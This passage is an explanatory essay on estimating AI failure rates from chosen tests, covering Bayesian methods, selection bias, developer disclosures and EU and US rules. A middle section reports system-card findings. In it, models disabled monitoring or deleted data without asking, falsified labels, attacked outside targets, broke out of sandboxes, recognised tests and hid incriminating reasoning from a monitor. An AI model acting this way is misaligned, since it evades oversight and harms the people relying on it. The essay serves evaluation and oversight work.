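$$\operatorname{E}\left[(1-r)^m\right]=\frac{1001}{1001+m},$$

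or 50% for the next thousand requests and 0.1% for the next million. The Jeffreys prior gives 71% and 3.2%.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a complete prior usually specifies more than anyone knows, and that when testing finds few or no failures, the conclusion can depend on the parts assumed without evidence. An assessor may be able to defend only one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that least supports the claim being assessed.

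Let θ be the prior confidence that $r$ is at most ε, and let the claim be that $r$ is at most $p$, where $p$ is larger than ε. After $n$ passes, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each rate by $(1-r)^n$, which is smaller for higher rates, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The least favourable prior follows in three steps:

- The probability θ at or below ε supports the claim. It shrinks most if all of it sits exactly at ε.
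- Any probability between ε and $p$ would also support the claim, so the least favourable prior puts none there.
- The remaining $1-\theta$ lies above $p$. It shrinks least if it sits just above $p$.

The posterior confidence in the claim is then at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Setting this equal to the required confidence $c$ and solving for $n$ gives

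$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{(1-\theta)\,c}{\theta\,(1-c)}.$$

Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A company aims to make its cars a hundred times safer than human drivers, and wants 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. It needs 69 million miles without a fatality if it starts out 90% confident that it has met its target, and 476 million if it starts out 10% confident. The classical method requires 275 million.

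Suppose the claim about the company's assistant is that its failure rate is at most one in 1,000, and the target is one in 10,000. The classical method requires 2,995 tests without a failure to support the claim.

| Prior confidence that the target is met (θ) | Clean tests for 95% posterior confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The method is conservative about everything except θ. Someone who is already 95% confident of meeting the stricter target needs no tests at all.

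No number of tests can support a claim stricter than ε, because all the favourable probability might be concentrated exactly at ε. Claims only slightly weaker than ε require many tests. With θ at 90%, supporting a limit of 1.1 in 10,000 takes about 75,000 clean tests, compared with 27,000 by the classical method.

A failure changes the least favourable prior. A nearly perfect system would almost never have failed, so the favourable probability shrinks most if it is all placed on the lowest rate the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one fatality per $10^{15}$ miles, since tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. After one fatality, showing a rate of at most 4.12 per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles with θ at 90%, compared with 1.15 billion with a uniform prior. If the floor were zero, a single failure would cut the confidence to zero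 and no later testing could restore it. An assistant's dose rule has no obvious equivalent of tyre or engine failures on which to base a floor.

The method also assumes that the tests match real use. The factor $(1-r)^n$ is the probability of passing $n$ random tests, so conservative inference does not correct for inputs that staff chose.

### Where the confidence could come from

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a longer version of the work, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest basing θ on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, reduced somewhat for doubts about the data. Suppose 18 of 20 earlier assistants that passed the same review met the target in use. That suggests a θ of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%. If θ were 68%, the company would need about 2,400 clean tests instead of 830.

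Simulations can also increase θ, and so can a simple safety mechanism that engineers can verify separately. For example, a self-driving car might have a conventional program that stops it. The assistant might have a filter that blocks any reply with a drug name next to a quantity, though the filter would miss instructions that don't name the drug, such as "take two of the blue ones".

An assessor must not count the same tests twice. Suppose the company starts at 50% and runs 1,000 clean tests, which gives a conservative posterior of 71%. If it then treats 71% as its prior and enters the same tests again, it gets 86%. Entering them four times in total gives 97%. Double counting can happen by accident when an expert who has read the test report supplies θ and the assessor then adds the tests from that report.

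Tests of an earlier version raise a similar difficulty. Zhao and colleagues show that these tests count in full only if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. Suppose the company is 99% confident of that, and 90% confident that the old version met the target of at most one failure in 10,000 requests. If the old version passed all 2,000 of its tests and the new version hasn't been tested, the conservative confidence that the new version fails at most once in 1,000 requests is 97%. If the old version passed all of 50,000 tests instead, that confidence drops to 37%.

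Zhao and colleagues call this a "too good to be true" case. A very long clean run suggests that the old version was far better than its target. Under the least favourable prior, that can be true only if the new version is worse, so the original 1% doubt grows. This is an artefact of assuming the worst about everything left unstated. The company could avoid it by stating more about how the versions are related, if it had evidence for that.

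### When conditions vary

Using a single overall failure rate means treating every test as equally informative, whatever the conditions. Popov (2025) objects to this for self-driving cars in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, because the risk depends on traffic, weather and the type of road. His model estimates a separate accident rate for each condition and the share of driving done in each, and updates both estimates as the cars drive.

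In his invented example, five cars drive 500 miles in total without an accident, and more of that distance than expected is in the most dangerous of five driving conditions. The accident-free miles in that condition lower the expected accident rate there from 0.66% to 0.47% per mile. But they also change the prediction of where the cars will drive in future, raising the expected share of driving in that condition from 10% to 23%. As a result, confidence that the overall accident rate is at most 0.3% falls from 82% to 76%. With the same prior, a model that uses only one overall rate raises that confidence to 91%. Conservative inference with one overall rate could not produce a fall either, because in such a model accident-free driving never lowers confidence in a low rate.

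The fall comes entirely from the changed shares. With Popov's figures, the expected overall rate rises from 0.229% to 0.245%, but it would have dropped to 0.195% if the shares had stayed at their prior values. Updating the shares makes sense if the cars were in ordinary service. It would be wrong if engineers had sent them to difficult roads on purpose, because the mileage would then reflect the engineers' choices. Likewise, the company's staff made 80% of their tests medical, but that is no reason to believe users ask more medical questions. Results from chosen tests should update the failure rate in each stratum, while the shares should come from logs.

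Popov also shows that failures can sharply lower the confidence conservative inference gives. If the cars have two accidents in the 500 miles, confidence that the rate is at most 0.2% falls from 41% to 0.003%, whereas his own model gives 34%.

### Sharing information between strata

Popov's model assumes that results in one condition are no evidence about the others. Estimating a single overall rate treats a result in one condition as equally good evidence about all of them. Hierarchical models treat the failure rates of related conditions as draws from a common distribution, which lets a result in one condition count as weaker evidence about the others.

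In the version that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use, that distribution has an average μ and a number ν that is larger when the strata are more alike. (They write it for success rates, but it works the same way for failures.) For known μ and ν, the estimate for a stratum with $k_h$ failures in $n_h$ tests is

$$\frac{k_h+\nu\mu}{n_h+\nu}.$$

The common distribution acts like ν extra tests in each stratum with the average failure rate, μ. Suppose μ is 1% and ν is 100 for medical requests, and the assistant fails 2 of 10 questions about infants. The estimate is 2.7%, far below the observed 20%. If it had failed 140 of 700, also 20%, the estimate would be 17.6%. The fewer tests a stratum has, the more its estimate moves towards the average. This makes the estimates steadier, but it can hide a dangerous stratum that staff have barely tested.

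The estimates also depend on which strata share a distribution. If the company used the same μ and ν for all three of its original strata, the estimate for ordinary requests would rise from zero to 0.33%, and the weighted overall rate from 0.104% to 0.40%. These increases would come from assuming that ordinary requests resemble medical ones, not from new data. A full hierarchical model estimates μ and ν from the data, but three strata provide little information about how much strata vary.

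Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues share information only within a domain, such as between two kinds of programming task, and treat programming and reasoning as unrelated. They tested four language models on two benchmarks in each domain. Both reasoning benchmarks involve reading comprehension, and three models had similar scores on both, but GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one and 55.2% on the other. Its result on the first would have been a poor guide to the second. The weights in this experiment came from the sizes of the benchmarks, not from real use.

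To avoid relying on one prior, they let the numbers that govern μ and ν vary over ranges and report the resulting range of posteriors. An assessor might say, for example, that average reliability in a domain is probably between 80% and 90%, with as much confidence as 30 to 100 observations would give.

The UK AI Security Institute has promoted hierarchical models for AI evaluation through its software framework, described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods. On a benchmark for agents, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters of results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026)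 uses a hierarchical model to compare novices who had a language model with those who had only the internet, across five tasks. The researchers chose this model after checking how well several models predicted results left out of the fitting, which is a sensible way to decide whether to share information.

None of this makes chosen tests a sample of real use. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all potential items similar to those in it. Their statistical models can estimate the second, but those items may still be unlike what users send.

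### When selection can be ignored

A Bayesian calculation uses the probability of everything the assessor observed, and that includes which inputs have results. Imagine a log in which every conversation has a verdict, but the assessor sees only the verdicts for conversations that staff tested. Let ψ describe how staff choose. The likelihood, which is the probability of the observations for given values of $r$ and ψ, adds up all the possibilities for the unseen verdicts:

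$$L(r,\psi)=\sum_{\text{unseen verdicts}}P(\text{all verdicts}\mid r)\;P(\text{selection}\mid\text{all verdicts},\psi).$$

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) shows when an analyst can omit the selection term. For Bayesian inference, two conditions are enough. The first is that the data are "missing at random", meaning that, given what the analyst has observed, the probability of the selection that occurred doesn't depend on the unseen verdicts. The selection term is then the same for every set of unseen verdicts, so it moves outside the sum. The second is that the parameters are distinct, which for a Bayesian means that $r$ and ψ are independent in the prior. When both conditions hold, the selection term has no effect on the posterior for $r$.

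If staff choose conversations only by topic and length, the analysis can ignore how they chose as long as it does two things. It must estimate a separate failure rate for each combination of topic and length, and weight each rate by that combination's share of real use. If it instead pools all the results in one beta distribution, the company's 12 failures in 1,000 would give a posterior centred near 1.2%, which is as misleading as the raw percentage because neither corrects for how staff chose.

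The second condition fails if how staff choose test requests is a clue to the failure rate. For example, a company might test its assistant on random requests if it trusts the assistant and on easy ones if it has doubts. An assessor who learns that staff picked easy requests should then expect a higher failure rate, even before seeing the results.

If staff decide when to stop testing using only results that the assessor also sees, stopping early satisfies Rubin's conditions for Bayesian inference, because the decision doesn't depend on how the tests they never ran would have turned out. The posterior after one failure in 473 random tests is therefore the same whether staff planned 473 from the start or extended an earlier run. The classical bound does need adjusting when the decision to stop depends on the observed results, because Rubin's conditions for classical inference rule out that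 dependence.

Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that statisticians had used the term in two senses. The first concerns only the selection that occurred, and it is enough to justify ignoring selection in a single Bayesian analysis. The second covers every selection that could have occurred, and an analyst who ignores selection needs it to claim that Bayesian intervals would perform well over many repetitions. Both are conditions on the analyst's model of how staff chose the inputs, and that model could be wrong.

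If staff avoid conversations that they expect to go badly, for reasons nobody recorded, the selection term has to stay. Let $k$ again be the chance that staff pick a failing conversation divided by the chance that they pick a passing one. A tested conversation then passes with probability

$$\frac{1-r}{1-r+kr}.$$

Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that staff choose fairly ($k=1$) or pick failing conversations a tenth as often ($k=0.1$), and uses a uniform prior for $r$. After 1,000 passes, the 95% upper limit is about 2.8%, compared with 0.3% if staff were known to choose fairly. The probability that staff avoided failures rises from 50% to 91%, because the uniform prior makes high failure rates likely, and an assistant that fails often is more likely to pass every test if staff avoid failures.

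Choosing which results to publish changes the likelihood too. If the company shows only the best of ten sets of 300 tests, the probability that it has a clean set to show is $1-(1-(1-r)^{300})^{10}$ instead of $(1-r)^{300}$. With a uniform prior, this raises the upper limit after a clean set from 1.0% to 1.4%.

### What each statement promises

A frequentist bound means only that the method used to calculate it is rarely wrong. A 95% Bayesian limit means that, given these results, there is a 95% probability that this assistant's failure rate is below the limit, if the prior and the statistical model are right. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a frequentist tool for AI evaluation, but acknowledges that the Bayesian statement is closer to how people already misread confidence intervals.

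*Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General, and Missing Data in Particular* (2011) points out that Bayesian intervals often perform better in repeated sampling than common large-sample approximations. When tests are chosen at random and produce many failures, Bayesian and frequentist methods usually give similar numbers.

If we don't know how staff selected the test conversations, we cannot tell from the tests alone how far the measured failure rate is from the true one. Suppose staff run so many tests that sampling error is negligible, and the measured failure rate is 0.5%. If they were equally likely to choose any conversation, the true rate is also 0.5%. If they were a tenth as likely to choose any given failing conversation as any given passing one, the true rate is about 4.8%.

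A frequentist who assumes only that $k$ is between 0.1 and 1 can report that the true rate is between 0.5% and 4.8%. The range is valid for every $k$ within those limits, but it doesn't show which end is more likely.

A Bayesian assessor who gives the two values of $k$ equal prior probability, and again uses a uniform prior for $r$, ends up 90% sure that the true rate is 4.8%. One who started out 90% sure that staff had chosen fairly ends up thinking the two rates about equally likely. Both move towards 4.8% because, if staff avoided failures, a range of true rates about nine times as wide would produce measurements close to 0.5%. More tests on conversations chosen the same way wouldn't settle their disagreement, since they would expect the same results under either explanation. They would have to find out how staff chose the conversations, or test some drawn at random.

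## What do current disclosures and rules require?

Outsiders usually have to judge a developer's tests from its system card. Three results from autumn 2026 show how much these disclosures can reveal. Two are in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the third, from Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos 5.2.

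| Test | Inputs | Failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra on coding tasks | Past tasks from OpenAI's own staff | 34 in 54,218 (0.063%) | 0.043% to 0.088% |
| Astra labelling data | One simulated research task, repeated | 17 in 10,000 (0.17%) | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| Mythos 5.2 in a weak sandbox | Scenarios that mostly require an escape | 3.1% of more than 1,800 | about 2.4% to 4.0% |

The intervals aren't the developers' own. They come from applying the Clopper-Pearson method to the published figures, as if all the tests were independent.

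### Reading the figures

The coding result comes closest to describing real use. OpenAI took tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra redo the last turn of each. It used only tasks with at least one tool call and whose conversation and files it could restore. A monitor model read Astra's reasoning and scored any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The 34 failures scored at least 3, the level for actions such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 failures on the same tasks, so OpenAI reports a fall of 53%.

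A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be due to a change in how well the monitor works. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's failures and only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have the same true failure rate. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, so the monitor may well catch a smaller share of Astra's failures. The cut-off also matters, because the monitor gave a score of 1 or 2 to 13.6% of Astra's tasks, over 200 times as many as scored 3 or more.

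OpenAI treats the result as a signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for customers, who use the model differently. It also checked for evaluation awareness and found signs of it in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The fall was 57% when OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such signs. That check can't remove tasks that a model recognised as tests without showing it in its reasoning.

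Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, produced the data-labelling result. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. All 10,000 runs used one simulated task, so they give a precise failure rate for that task but almost no information about others. Apollo concluded that the low rates it saw were not substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned. It had only three days for testing, and at the highest reasoning effort Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of the samples.

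The same card shows how much a prompt's wording can change a failure rate. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions had no rule about internet access. That fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly prohibited it, so either result would mislead a reader who saw it alone.

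Anthropic's sandbox test was deliberately harsh, since most scenarios could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. If the models faced similar numbers of scenarios, chance could easily explain the gap between 3.1% and 3.3%, but not the fall from 21%. However, Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, so the fall could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests or both. Anthropic says this suspicion makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. Its overall judgement that the risk is low also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research into the model's internals.

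Some headline claims give no figures. OpenAI reports in the summary of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of tests. A test set the size of AdvBench would usually miss a halving of a 1% failure rate, so two quite different models could look similar on it.

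### Kaur's standard for a clean result

In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by leading developers, Kaur found only one yes-or-no harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests. None of the disclosures gave the information about correlated results that a reader would need to interpret the rate. Astra's card gives several exact pairs of numbers, but it also lacks the information about correlation, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 54,218 coding tasks came from the same employee or project.

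Kaur also sets out what a developer may claim after a run of tests without a failure. The weakest permitted claim is an upper confidence bound, which any number of tests can support. Stronger claims are about how far the result should cut the odds of a given failure rate, relative to half that rate. Rearranging Kaur's figures gives the strongest such claim for each number of tests:

| Clean tests | Failure rate of 1% | Failure rate of 0.1% | Failure rate of 0.01% |
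|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | Odds cut tenfold | Upper bound only | Upper bound only |
| 2,100 | Odds cut a hundredfold | Odds halved | Upper bound only |
| 10,000 | Odds cut a hundredfold | Odds cut a hundredfold | Upper bound only |
| 100,000 | Odds cut a hundredfold | Odds cut a hundredfold | Odds cut a hundredfold |

A developer whose system has no failures on AdvBench could claim that this result cuts the odds of a 1% failure rate tenfold. Kaur considers that a stronger statement than any in current system cards. For a failure that might happen once in 10,000 requests, the developer could claim only that the rate is below about one in 174.

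These permissions assume that the tests are independent, the scoring rule is fixed and the verdicts are correct. The developer also needs a linking assumption, which is usually the hardest part to defend. The number of tests required also depends on the choice of half the rate as the alternative. Cutting the odds of a 1% rate tenfold takes 458 clean tests against an alternative of 0.5%, 230 against zero and about 2,280 against 0.9%.

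Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each model and each category of harm. They include:

- the kind of trial (a prompt or a whole attack campaign), the number of trials and the number of failures
- the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between results
- confidence bounds, with and without an allowance for that correlation
- how often the procedure makes a known-bad system fail, and how often an acceptable one
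- how far the test prompts are from each part of real use, including attacks
- the strongest claim that the design supports

Kaur thinks laboratories already have all the data they need to complete the template. They do have the counts, but they don't have data on how often a procedure makes an acceptable system fail, which is hard to estimate. Knowing how far the inputs are from real use is also a weak substitute for knowing how the developer chose them.

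The template has no field for the grader's error rates, so a developer could fill in every line and still report a rate that consists mostly of false alarms. The template also has no field for discarded runs, although Kaur separately recommends that developers register their tests in advance, which makes such runs harder to hide.

### Binding and voluntary duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing. These duties are meant to find and reduce risks. The Act doesn't require providers to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, and it sets no sample size or confidence level.

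The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are more statistical. Developers must test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand. The test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. A chat assistant doesn't fall under these rules just because it uses a powerful model.

A code of practice published in 2025 spells out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their mandatory duties. Signing it is voluntary. Signatories promise that their evaluations of systemic risk will have external validity, meaning that the results carry over to situations outside the test. They also promise to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they look for evaluators and can't find any. A linking assumption has to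 supply external validity, so the code addresses the main weakness of chosen inputs, although it doesn't require random sampling.

In the United States, signatories of the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and Reuters reported in December 2026 that minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could assess these controls without drawing a single test input or measuring the failure rate of the company's model. Kaur wants independent evaluators to judge whether a test's size, coverage and design are adequate for the claim the developer bases on it.

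Official advice on statistics is also mostly voluntary. Keller and colleagues' work on separating benchmark accuracy from accuracy on similar items is guidance from the US standards agency NIST and imposes no duty on developers. *Statement 26*, part of the Australian government's guidance for its own agencies, requires them to separate test data from development data, give testers some independence from developers and decide how to tell a pass from a failure. It only recommends the steps that matter most for chosen inputs, which include recording how much real-world testing an agency did and why it picked those cases, and working out whether the results are statistically significant.

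### Should the law demand random samples?

Some researchers want regulators to go much further. Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, criticise the draft AI Act and the European standards work that accompanied it for treating real guarantees of performance as unrealistic and too complex. To approve a system without such guarantees, they argue, creates a false impression of trust that is "at best naive and at worst grossly negligent". They want every conformity assessment, the check a product must pass before sale, to include three things:

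- a precise definition of the application, as a distribution from which testers can draw inputs
- minimum performance requirements that depend on the risk
- tests on independent random samples from that distribution

Suppose the company sells its assistant to a hospital. The company could define the application as questions that nurses type on the wards, set a limit of one failure in 1,000, and have an outsider draw 2,995 such questions at random. If the assistant passed them all, the hospital would have direct evidence about the failure rate in its own use. The Act as adopted requires thresholds set in advance and representative data, but not independent random samples.

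One objection is that random samples of ordinary use miss rare, severe failures. An assistant that recommended a fatal dose once in a million requests would pass the hospital's test 99.7% of the time, but would do so about ten times a month in a service with 10 million monthly requests. Nessler and colleagues could answer that their requirements depend on risk, so a regulator could set a stricter limit for fatal doses. But showing a rate below one in 10 million would require about 30 million random requests without a failure, and a grader that almost never marks an acceptable answer as a failure.

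A skilled attacker can provide evidence about severe failures much more efficiently than ordinary benchmark prompts can. Suppose an attack campaign breaks 90% of unacceptable systems and 10% of acceptable ones, while an unacceptable system fails on one benchmark prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on one in 2,000. Kaur calculates that surviving the campaign is then as much evidence that a system is acceptable as passing about 4,400 benchmark prompts. However, the two kinds of test may be measuring different dangers.

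The other objection is that open-ended systems have no settled distribution to sample from. People's requests to a general assistant keep changing, and attackers adapt to its replies. Kaur treats real use as a mixture of ordinary requests, requests that resemble misuse and deliberate attacks, but there is no agreed share for each. If approval requires a defined distribution, a regulator might not be able to approve a general assistant as a whole. The regulator could still approve particular uses, such as the one on the hospital's wards, and leave the company responsible for any others.

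Nessler and colleagues focus on how often a system fails in a defined application. Their critics are more concerned with whether a system often fails on a rare kind of request, or whether a determined attacker can cause a catastrophe at all. A regulator that shares both concerns could require both kinds of test.

The AI Act makes a similar division but assigns the tests to different products. It requires representative data for high-risk systems, which have an intended purpose, and adversarial testing for the most capable general-purpose models. If the company's assistant doesn't count as high-risk, the provider of the underlying model may have to test that model adversarially, but neither rule requires anyone to test the assistant on a representative sample of what its users ask.
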